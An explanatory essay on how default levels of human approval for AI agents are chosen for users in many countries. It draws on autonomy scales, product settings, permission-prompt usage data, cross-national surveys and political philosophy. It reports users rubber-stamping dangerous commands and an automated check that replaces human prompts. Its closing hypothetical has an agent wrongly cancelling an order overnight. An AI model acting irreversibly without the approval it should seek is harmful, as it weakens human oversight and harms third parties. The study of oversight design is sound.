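# Setting default levels of human control for AI systems used in many countries

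## What a default level of human control is and who sets it

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Its level of human control is how much a person must approve, supervise or be able to stop before or while it acts. For example, an agent told to pay its owner's electricity bill could ask first, preparing the payment and waiting for the owner to agree. It could pay unless stopped, announcing the payment and sending the money after, say, a day if nobody objects. Or it could pay and report afterwards. If the owner is asleep or busy and doesn't respond, an agent that asks first leaves the bill unpaid, while one that pays unless stopped sends the money after a day. If the agent pays and reports afterwards, the money has already gone, and the owner has to recover any mistaken payment from the supplier.

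Suppose the product asks before paying unless somebody changes the setting. Asking first is then the default, the level of human control that applies when nobody has chosen another. Suppose the maker also lets users switch to "pay unless stopped" but never to "pay and report". "Pay unless stopped" is then the floor, the least human control allowed, and no country setting, business customer or user may go below it. The permitted range is the set of levels users or businesses may choose from, running from the floor up to the most restrictive setting. In this example, it contains only "pay unless stopped" and asking first.

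In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents buy things without seeing the user's card number. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI requires that check for every purchase, according to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so the floor, the default and the strictest setting are currently the same. The company expects that users will eventually let agents buy things without approving each purchase, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time periods. The floor would then drop, and somebody would have to choose a default from more than one level.

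### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades, usually on scales where a higher number means more machine autonomy and less human control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the three ways of paying a bill are consecutive levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level seven it acts and then informs the human.

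The best-known scale today covers cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it under the number J3016, with six levels:

- **Level 0:** the person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the car helps with either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the car handles both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise throughout.
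- **Level 3:** the system drives under certain conditions, and the person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system drives under certain conditions and needs nobody on standby, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.
- **Level 5:** the system drives wherever a human driver could.

The SAE levels define who drives and who must be ready to take over. They don't account for how much harm a failure would do, so a Level 2 system is still Level 2 whether it is in slow traffic or at motorway speed. They also fit poorly with work made up of separate steps, some of them irreversible, such as completing a payment, because driving has no equivalent of such a step.

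*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. For the electricity bill, the roles are roughly as follows.

| Level | User's role | How the bill gets paid | What the user controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the payment; the agent fills in details on request | The whole task |
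| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts the payment; the user edits it, and either can finish the job | The plan, and the work itself at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the month's bills and asks which account to use | Feedback and preferences; the user can pause the agent but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares everything and asks for a yes or no | Sign-off on consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck |
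| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; the user can read a log | An emergency switch that shuts off all activity |

An agent that asks before paying is at level 4, and one that pays and then reports is at level 5. An agent that pays unless stopped does not clearly fit any level, because the approver at level 4 has to say yes and the observer at level 5 can halt the agent but cannot stop a single payment.

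Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, put more weight on the agent's record. They describe four stages, from an assistant that only recommends to an agent that people govern through general policies, and would let agents advance only on evidence of safety. The two positions are compatible. A good record can show that a looser setting is safe enough to offer, but somebody still has to decide whether to offer it and whether to make it the default.

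The user-role scale has the same main gap as the SAE levels, which is that a user's role doesn't indicate how much is at stake or whether an action can be reversed. Someone who approves a €40 bill and someone who approves the transfer of their life savings are both approvers. Feng and colleagues discuss which levels suit high-stakes work, but they don't define the levels by stakes. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on assessing agents from their code, scores an agent's impact as well as the oversight it receives. Stakes matter to users too. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and found them more willing to delegate travel and communication than health.

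Irreversible actions may be rare enough to single out for human approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its Claude models were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude itself classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system.

Both scales also describe the role a person is supposed to play, which may differ from what the person does. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent on a statistical analysis. The analysts were nominally making the decisions, but 86% of the time they chose the option the agent had been instructed to favour.

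### Who can set the level

A legislature or regulator can require human oversight for some uses, as the EU does for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and a developer that wants to sell there has to build its product to comply. Feng and colleagues suggest an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would state the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate. If the agent gets a new tool or operating environment, the certificate could become invalid, and the developer would have to apply for renewal.

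The developer decides which settings exist. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options for connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The standard menu for setting a default across a whole account leaves out "Allow all actions", which a user may find only in the settings for an individual app or connected account. The developer can also require more than a click, as OpenAI does on certain websites by making users watch while its ChatGPT agent works.

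A business customer then chooses the default for its staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents in company workspaces need human approval by default for actions that change data, though whoever builds the agent can change this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that administrators of Claude Code, its coding agent, can set a default for the whole organisation or turn off the more automatic mode. Users then choose from the options that remain.

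When two of these parties disagree, the one higher up normally prevails if it wants more control. An employee might want ChatGPT to work in the company's files without asking for approval, while the employer requires approval. The employer's requirement holds because, in OpenAI's system, a user's saved approval does not override workspace restrictions. It also does not override OpenAI's own safety protections, and ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action without giving the user a chance to approve it.

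The outcome is less clear-cut when the higher party wants less human control. Garner Health made Claude Code's automatic mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A cautious employee can usually go back to approving actions by hand with a keyboard shortcut, but now has to make that switch.

Developers and lawmakers can also disagree. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. If a country passed such a law, the company would have to comply or stay out of that country, even if it still disagreed. Sometimes an outside party decides. Constantin notes that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, whatever the traveller and the developer have agreed.

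### Why the default matters when users can change it

Many people never open the settings, and some who do take the default as the maker's advice. Economists have measured the effect of defaults in retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new staff in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, who had to sign up themselves. Many of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

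A default that makes an AI system ask first interrupts the user at every action, so users would probably change it sooner than a pension default, which is easy to forget about.

Usage data from Claude Code fit that expectation. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the product asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%, so even experienced users kept the default in most sessions. Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, and adds that part of it may come from users configuring the product to suit their preferences. The figures compare accounts of different ages, so some of the rise could also come from users with doubts giving up the product early.

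Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, though harder tasks could also explain some of the increase. It is doubtful how far this applies to paying bills, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works before releasing it. Anthropic also expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as finance, where checking an agent's output takes real effort.

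By the summer of 2026 the erosion had gone further. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts bypassed, and that users who did see a prompt approved it 97% of the time. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced one permission prompt during a coding job with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but that would not explain the decline. Feng and colleagues had flagged such rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that rely on an approver.

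Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. In this mode, an automated check replaces most of the prompts. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. People who had pinned a default kept it, and others who had picked a different mode got a one-time offer to switch. Everyone on those plans who had never chosen a mode was switched to auto mode automatically.

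OpenAI chose a different default for a similar product. *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide, advises users to start most tasks in a mode that asks for approval. In the desktop app, users must enable the looser modes in the settings before they can select them. The two companies also differ in which actions need approval. OpenAI's coding agent edits files and runs routine commands inside its workspace without asking, but asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace, whereas Claude Code's old default required approval for each action.

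### One value for several publics

A company that sells one AI agent worldwide has to set a default level of human control for customers who don't choose their own. Its customers belong to several publics, where a public is the people of one country, considered as a group whose preferences can be surveyed or represented. Suppose most people in one country want the agent to ask before it pays a bill, and most people in another want it to pay and then report. No single default matches both preferences, and many people in each country will keep whichever one the company ships, so someone has to decide whose preferences it follows.

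## What people in different countries say they want

A company setting one default for several countries could start by finding out what people in each one want. Researchers have run many cross-national surveys about AI. Some measure attitudes to AI, such as whether people like it, trust it or would use it, and others measure support for regulation. Only a few measure how much human control people want, and only those bear directly on a default. Someone can be enthusiastic about AI agents, favour strict rules for the companies that make them, and still want to approve every electricity payment personally.

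Even within one survey, people's attitudes toward AI can differ widely from how much control they want to keep. For the ninth round of its international survey series, Global Dialogues, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Of these, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide community matters for them. About half wanted AI to help them understand the issues and then to decide themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so part of the reluctance was about handing over the decision at all, whether to a person or an AI.

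Support for regulation is an equally poor guide to the control people want. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They first asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and the average answer in all seven countries was clearly on the agree side. They then asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, which differed in their aim (innovation or safety), who would be in charge (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international. In this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers measure how much a feature matters to people by comparing how often they pick proposals with and without it.

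People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on who should be in charge and on national or international rules. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072). Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred to have governments in charge, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

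Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI but had one of the weakest preferences for safety, so a public can want regulation without making safety its top priority. A preference for safety also doesn't imply a particular level of human control. To make agents safe, a government could require a person to approve every payment or accept an automated check like the one Anthropic built into Claude Code. The proposals in the experiment didn't mention human approval.

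### How much control people ask for

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about control more directly in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it, and weighted both samples to represent Swiss adults. Respondents picked the best of four arrangements for each of seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing a job applicant to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. The percentages below are averages over the seven decisions, and the few remaining respondents answered "I don't know".

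| Arrangement | What it means | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | The system decides by itself | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decision with human oversight | The system decides, but a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI-assisted human decision | A person decides, with advice from the system | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | A person decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

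These arrangements only roughly match an agent's settings. An agent that prepares a whole bill payment and then asks a person to approve or reject it falls somewhere between "AI decision with human oversight" and "AI-assisted human decision". Those two options together made up 72% of answers in 2022 and 67% in 2023. "AI only" is closest to an agent that pays and reports afterwards, and few people chose it in either year.

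People's preferences also depended on the stakes. In 2023 about 40% thought that only humans should make the most serious decisions, such as those about prisoners and therapy. But in all seven cases an institution decides about a person, and that person isn't the one who would approve the decision. Someone who wants a human judge or doctor to decide might still let an agent pay the electricity bill.

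Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm to make the decision in ten situations, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. This fits the Swiss demand for human involvement, but participants could not choose the shared arrangements that most Swiss respondents favoured, such as software preparing a decision and a person approving it.

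The choice of situations may also matter a great deal. Two of the three researchers, Sunstein and Reisch, had asked the same kind of question in *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023). They reported that people split about equally between the human and the algorithm, but called that result highly preliminary. The earlier study used different situations and groups that they did not describe as nationally representative, so it would be rash to conclude that people turned against algorithms between 2023 and 2025.

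The best evidence on agents themselves comes from the sixth Global Dialogue, which had more than a thousand participants in 2025. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if that makes the agents slower. Among participants who used AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error, and three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important. Some of them might accept looser control over a payment they could easily reverse, though the published findings don't test that trade-off.

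They also don't say how the eight in ten divided by country, but they do report regional differences in trust. About a third of participants in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and their confidence in government was lower, while Europeans leaned towards public institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that the oversight people ask for is often related to whether their society trusts institutions or technology more, but it gives no figures. Even if the link is real, it could support different defaults. Europeans who trust regulators might want the law to require approval, or they might feel safe enough under the law to let agents act alone.

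Most survey respondents take only seconds to answer questions about products they may never have used. Deliberative polls are designed to measure what people would want after some thought. Organisers recruit a sample meant to represent the population, give participants balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

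In November 2025 the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran such a poll on AI agents with 503 people in the US and India, together with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. A company that shipped a looser default to save users' time could therefore lose cautious customers who would otherwise have tried the product. The lab's and Meta's published summaries give no separate percentages for Americans and Indians, so they don't show whether the two publics wanted the same amount of approval.

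An earlier poll, in October 2024, covered 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the lab, participants were positive about agents but wanted control over their interactions with them. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what was being done. They preferred that users actively choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have the company set a default or ask only once. If they felt the same about approving payments, they would want the agent to make each new user choose a level of control.

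### Differences between countries and within them

None of the agent studies gives national percentages for how much control people want, so the size of the differences between countries has to come from attitude surveys. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers collected in July and August 2023 from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements about using AI in a particular role. The table gives the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

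| What the respondent would do | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Talk through a minor mental health problem with an AI service | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Let an AI teacher teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

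Willingness was very high in Egypt, for example, and much lower in France. The statement about day-to-day tasks comes closest to describing an agent, and a bare majority agreed with it even in the least willing country. For the other three roles, most people were willing in some countries and unwilling in others. None of the statements mentions approval or supervision, so a person could agree to a diagnosis by AI while assuming that a human doctor would check it.

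The countries' populations differ in ways that affect willingness, such as how much people trust information online. After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for this trust, along with optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness and gender, the gap between the most and least willing countries was still nearly 30 percentage points. Even so, nationality explains little of the disagreement among individuals.

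This is because country accounts for only about 8% of the variation that remains after the adjustment in the study's statistical model. The model divides that variation into three parts, measured on the log-odds scale used for yes-or-no answers. The variance between countries is 0.54, and the study's other figures imply a variance of about 3.0 between people in the same country. The third part, unexplained differences among one person's answers about the four roles, always equals about 3.3 in this type of model, which brings the total to roughly 6.9. The study also reports a clustering figure of 0.52, which is easy to mistake for the effect of country but combines differences between countries with differences between individuals.

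In a study of richer countries, differences between countries accounted for an even smaller share of the variance, about 2%. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries about eight possible reasons for a government to use algorithms or AI in its decisions, such as reducing fraud or avoiding officials' biases. Overall, 55.6% accepted at least five of the reasons, ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. The two studies' shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different questions and models. One would also expect less variation among Canada and 15 European countries than among a group that includes Egypt, India and Sweden.

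Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 40% of people in one and 70% in the other want an agent to ask before it pays a bill. Despite the 30-point gap, country explains only about 9% of the variation in preferences, because people within each country disagree so much. If a company makes asking first the default everywhere, 45% of people get a default they don't want. Following the majority in each country lowers that to 35%, so national defaults help in this case but leave most of the mismatch in place.

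Now suppose the figures are 70% and 90%. Following each country's majority would give both countries the same default, so separate national settings would achieve nothing. Whether national majorities fall on different sides therefore matters more than how much of the variation is explained by country. Majorities can differ even when country explains very little, as with the figures for France and Italy. In high-stakes settings, eight in ten respondents want to give permission before an agent acts. This may well be the majority view in almost every country, though only national samples could confirm it.

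Preferences also differ within countries. Sidhu and colleagues sampled Belgium's two main language communities separately, and at least half of the Dutch speakers accepted a majority of the reasons, while fewer than half of the French speakers did. In Switzerland, French speakers found AI less acceptable than German speakers did. Swiss people with university degrees wanted less human control in 2023 than those with other advanced qualifications. Across the 35 countries in the study by Yankouskaya and colleagues, men's estimated willingness to accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor was 49.3% and women's was 34.8%. This gap within countries is half as large as the adjusted gap between the most and least willing countries.

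Many people may have no strong preference on which to base a default. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues asked 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI products that differed on 11 ethical principles, including privacy, fairness and freedom. Preferences varied by country, but when the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices, the largest of the four groups, with 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. These principles are much broader than the question of whether users should approve an AI's payment beforehand or read about it afterwards, so some of these people could still care about that question.

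*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions for an AI model that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote in their own words. Nearly half asked for truthfulness, while each other value was requested by fewer than a quarter. Respondents often distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A survey can easily miss that distinction, because a person who says agents should be able to pay bills on their own may mean only that the option should exist.

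People who want agents to suit their culture may still dislike a setting based on their country. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants in the 2024 poll preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that Americans and Indians also preferred tailored agents, but wanted the agent to ask about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language. A national default infers preferences from location. These questions concerned cultural norms in general, so participants might be more tolerant of a national default for payments, especially one they could quickly change.

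### How stable the answers are

Preferences can change quickly enough to make a survey outdated. In the 17 months between the two Swiss surveys, the share of answers that called for a human to decide without AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. The share that found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. Demand for human control grew significantly in five of the seven cases. Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI, but they had no comparison group that had not experienced it, so other factors may have contributed.

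Even so, the change would not necessarily have altered a default. Averaged over the seven decisions, the most popular arrangement in both years was for a human to decide with AI assistance. Total support for a human decision, with or without AI, rose from 60% to 66%, and a company following the majority would have kept the same setting. The growth was in the minority that wanted no AI involvement, and that group needs a way to turn the agent off more than a different default.

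Even a brief description in a survey can change people's answers. When Kaiser and colleagues briefly described the data behind the algorithm, the majority preferring the human decision-maker shrank by 11 percentage points. Briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by only 3 points, and with both descriptions it was 8 points smaller than with neither. People who had good experiences with algorithms tended to prefer the algorithm once they knew about its data. An 11-point shift is about a third of the gap between the two countries in the electricity example, so two surveys with different introductions could produce what looks like a difference between countries.

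Discussion has tended to make people more comfortable with AI. After the October 2024 poll, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and in several countries many more saw benefits in AI. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. About a thousand other people answered the same surveys without joining the discussions, so the organisers could separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. The Swiss had become less comfortable with AI, but they had mostly encountered it through everyday life and the media, without balanced briefings or a chance to question experts.

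Experience may also narrow some differences. In a 2023 poll on chatbots in four countries, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that chatbot users and non-users generally moved towards each other during the discussions. Non-users, for instance, started out much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. If countries differ partly because AI use is more common in some than in others, those differences could shrink as use spreads. A company would then have reason to repeat its surveys before building a separate setting for each country.

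### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of these samples come from online panels. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that these panels often overrepresent urban, educated and digitally skilled people, which could make people seem more willing to use AI than they are. The bias is probably larger where fewer people are online, so it could also distort comparisons between countries.

The Global Dialogues have the same problem, and their national samples are much smaller. In the ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35, and the 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but its account of the ninth round says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll and does not aim for precision at country level. A company can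 take the results as a sign that a preference is widespread, but can't use them to decide what to ship in a particular country, such as Kenya or Korea.

Translation adds another source of error. Professionals translated the 35-country survey's questions into local languages and then back again to catch mistakes. But people can interpret even a faithful translation differently. Yankouskaya and colleagues think some respondents took "companion" to mean a practical assistant while others imagined emotional closeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale avoided translation by using answers in English, which excluded everyone who doesn't speak it. Questions about control could be especially prone to translation errors, because the differences between "checking", "approving" and "supervising" an agent matter to a product and may be lost in another language.

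Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence that is more common in some countries than in others. In the 35-country survey, agreement always meant willingness to use AI, so acquiescence would have made a country look more willing than it was in all four roles. China scored high both there and on Lundgren and Tallberg's statement that AI requires regulation, which is consistent with acquiescence. But India scored high on willingness and near the bottom on regulation, so acquiescence can't explain all the national differences, though it may explain some. Questions that make people choose between options, like those in the Swiss study and the conjoint experiment, largely avoid the problem.

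Most people were imagining the situation they were asked about, which is the hardest weakness in this evidence to fix. The Swiss and 35-country data date from 2023 or earlier, and Sidhu and colleagues collected theirs in 2019 and 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants in the sixth Global Dialogue knew AI well, but almost none of them had let it handle money. When they said they wanted to approve payments, they were predicting how they would feel about a product they hadn't tried.

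What people say they want can differ from how they use AI systems. Claude Code's users approved the vast majority of the permission requests they saw, and many turned the requests off. Those users were mostly programming, and the published figures aren't broken down by country, so it is unclear whether Germans or Indians would behave the same way with a payment agent. People who approve most requests may also still value being asked. For example, a customer may approve a hundred correct bills and want to be asked only so that they can refuse a wrong one.

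Keeping a default doesn't prove that people want it either, because many keep whatever they are given, as the pension savers did. A company could learn more by having new users in each country choose a level of control before the agent makes its first payment, with no option preselected, and asking them again after the agent has handled real bills for a few months.

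## Whose preferences should count

Even with perfect surveys, a company would not know whose answers to follow when people in different countries disagree. It needs a reason to side with one country's public, look for a compromise, or ignore them all and ask its customers. Political philosophers have long argued about who should have a say in which decisions. They mostly had states in mind, but some now apply the same arguments to AI.

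In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people hold different values and are unlikely to persuade each other to change them. A developer that built a single moral doctrine into its product would be imposing it on everyone who disagreed, even if the doctrine were true. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) add that somebody must be able to justify an AI system's actions to the people they influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) names four parties to consider: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant that disproportionately favours one of them is badly aligned.

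A product sold worldwide operates in many societies at once, so "society" has to be divided further. At least five groups have a plausible claim to decide the default: the individual user, everyone the agent's actions affect, the public of the country where people use it, the public of the developer's home country, and the public of all countries together.

### Five groups with a claim

Users' preferences should count most when the consequences fall only on them. When an agent pays its owner's electricity bill, for example, the owner provides the money, reads the prompts and sorts out any mistake. Gabriel makes a more general argument using John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people choosing rules for AI this way would want opportunities for human control,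 partly for safety and partly because they value running their own lives.

Users may also need protection from the developer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses assistants that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. For example, a developer could gain from an agent that pays without asking if it earned a fee on every payment. But a default applies to users who haven't chosen a setting, so following their wishes means either guessing what each user would choose or requiring them to choose.

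An AI agent's actions often affect people who never installed it. According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Goodin (2007) defended a very broad version of this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. As Fung and Gray (2024) explain in *The All-Affected Principle*, Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. The word "possibly" matters because who is actually affected depends on the decision's outcome, which nobody knows before the vote.

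Taken literally, this principle gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that people in Latin America should vote in US elections. There are milder versions of the principle. Fung and Gray point out that people can also have influence by speaking at a public hearing or having a union, and that a law can require decision-makers to review how they affect outsiders. Goodin noted that the principle could also limit what a group may decide, instead of enlarging the group. Customers in one country could then decide how AI agents handle their own money, but not how the agents treat strangers abroad.

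The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to the people a decision binds or coerces. Vuko Andrić defends it in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022). In one of his test cases, a state must subsidise either its metal industry or its timber industry, and citizens of another state have a massive economic interest in the choice. Those foreigners get a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle, because a subsidy neither binds nor coerces them. By the same reasoning, each country's public should decide, through its legislature, whether agents used there must ask for approval. This argument applies better to a mandatory floor than to a default, because a default doesn't bind anyone who can change it.

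National self-determination also favours the country of use. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose work Fung and Gray introduce, argues that self-determination begins with a group that shares values and priorities and governs itself accordingly. Outsiders who gain influence without sharing those priorities can undermine self-determination, even when the group's decisions affect them. People in one country may accept occasional mistaken payments to save time, and their banks and courts will have to deal with the mistakes.

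People in the developer's home country have a claim based on power and responsibility. Their legislature can order the developer to change the product or inspect its offices, while a small importing country may only be able to ban it. If voters could stop a company from harming people abroad and don't, they arguably share the blame. This is a good reason to let them forbid dangerous settings everywhere, but a poor reason to let them choose how often a shopkeeper on another continent sees a prompt. Jennifer Rubenstein, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, explores the reverse of the all-affected principle, that people a decision doesn't affect should have no influence over it.

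Gabriel gives three reasons to look for principles that people in all countries could share. First, a national majority may support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't by itself give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, decent national principles can still conflict with one another. Third, a global technology may be hard to divide up, as with the internet, where the basic design still has influence everywhere despite local interventions. Gabriel considers human rights a promising source of common ground, but they are too general to settle whether an agent should ask before paying a bill.

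People in different countries may not want to decide jointly, either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international to national regulation of AI, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Goodin (2010) pointed out in *Global democracy* that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before everyone could vote. Similarly, developers could publish their floors and explain any changes long before anyone organised a worldwide vote.

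### An agent that negotiates across a border

Suppose a furniture shop in country A uses an AI agent to negotiate by email with a carpenter in country B for forty chairs. Most people in A are happy for agents to make and cancel deals on their own. Most people in B want a person to approve each step. The agent's developer is based in country C, where most people want agents to announce what they are about to do and wait an hour for objections. One night the agent misreads a message from the carpenter as a refusal and decides to cancel the order. The carpenter has already bought the timber, and everyone at the shop is asleep.

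| Who decides | Setting | What happens to the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user (the shop) | Act and report, which the shop prefers because it saves time | The agent cancels at once |
| Everyone affected | Probably ask first, if influence depends on how much each side has to lose | The agent waits until morning, and someone may notice the mistake |
| Country A's public | Act and report | The agent cancels at once |
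| Country C's public | Act unless stopped | The agent waits an hour and then cancels |
| All publics together | Depends on how the votes are counted | Unclear |

The carpenter's loss is a spillover, a harm or benefit that one country's setting causes for people in another. Of the five groups, only "everyone affected" includes the carpenter as someone harmed. B's public has no separate row because the shop uses the agent in A.

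B's government could dispute that. The agent's emails arrive in B and cause harm there, so B could pass a law requiring human approval whenever an agent deals with its residents. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin observes that states already apply some laws to foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting their currency. But B's law would then bind the shop in A. The all-subjected principle, which seemed to keep each country's decisions separate, would therefore give the shop's owner, a foreigner, a claim to help write B's law.

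Leaving the matter to the two parties would depend on each being free to refuse to deal with agents. An airline can refuse, but a carpenter who needs the order may not be able to. In another chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, Thomas Christiano examines the idea that bargaining power should match how much each side has at stake. In practice, the side with more at stake often has less power because its alternatives to a deal are worse.

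Human approval also might not help the carpenter much. The approver would be a shop employee who doesn't represent the carpenter and may approve the cancellation without reading it, as most testers did with a dangerous command in the coding experiment. The carpenter might be better off with a right to reverse a cancellation within a day. Having a claim to influence the rules therefore doesn't show that the rules should require human approval.

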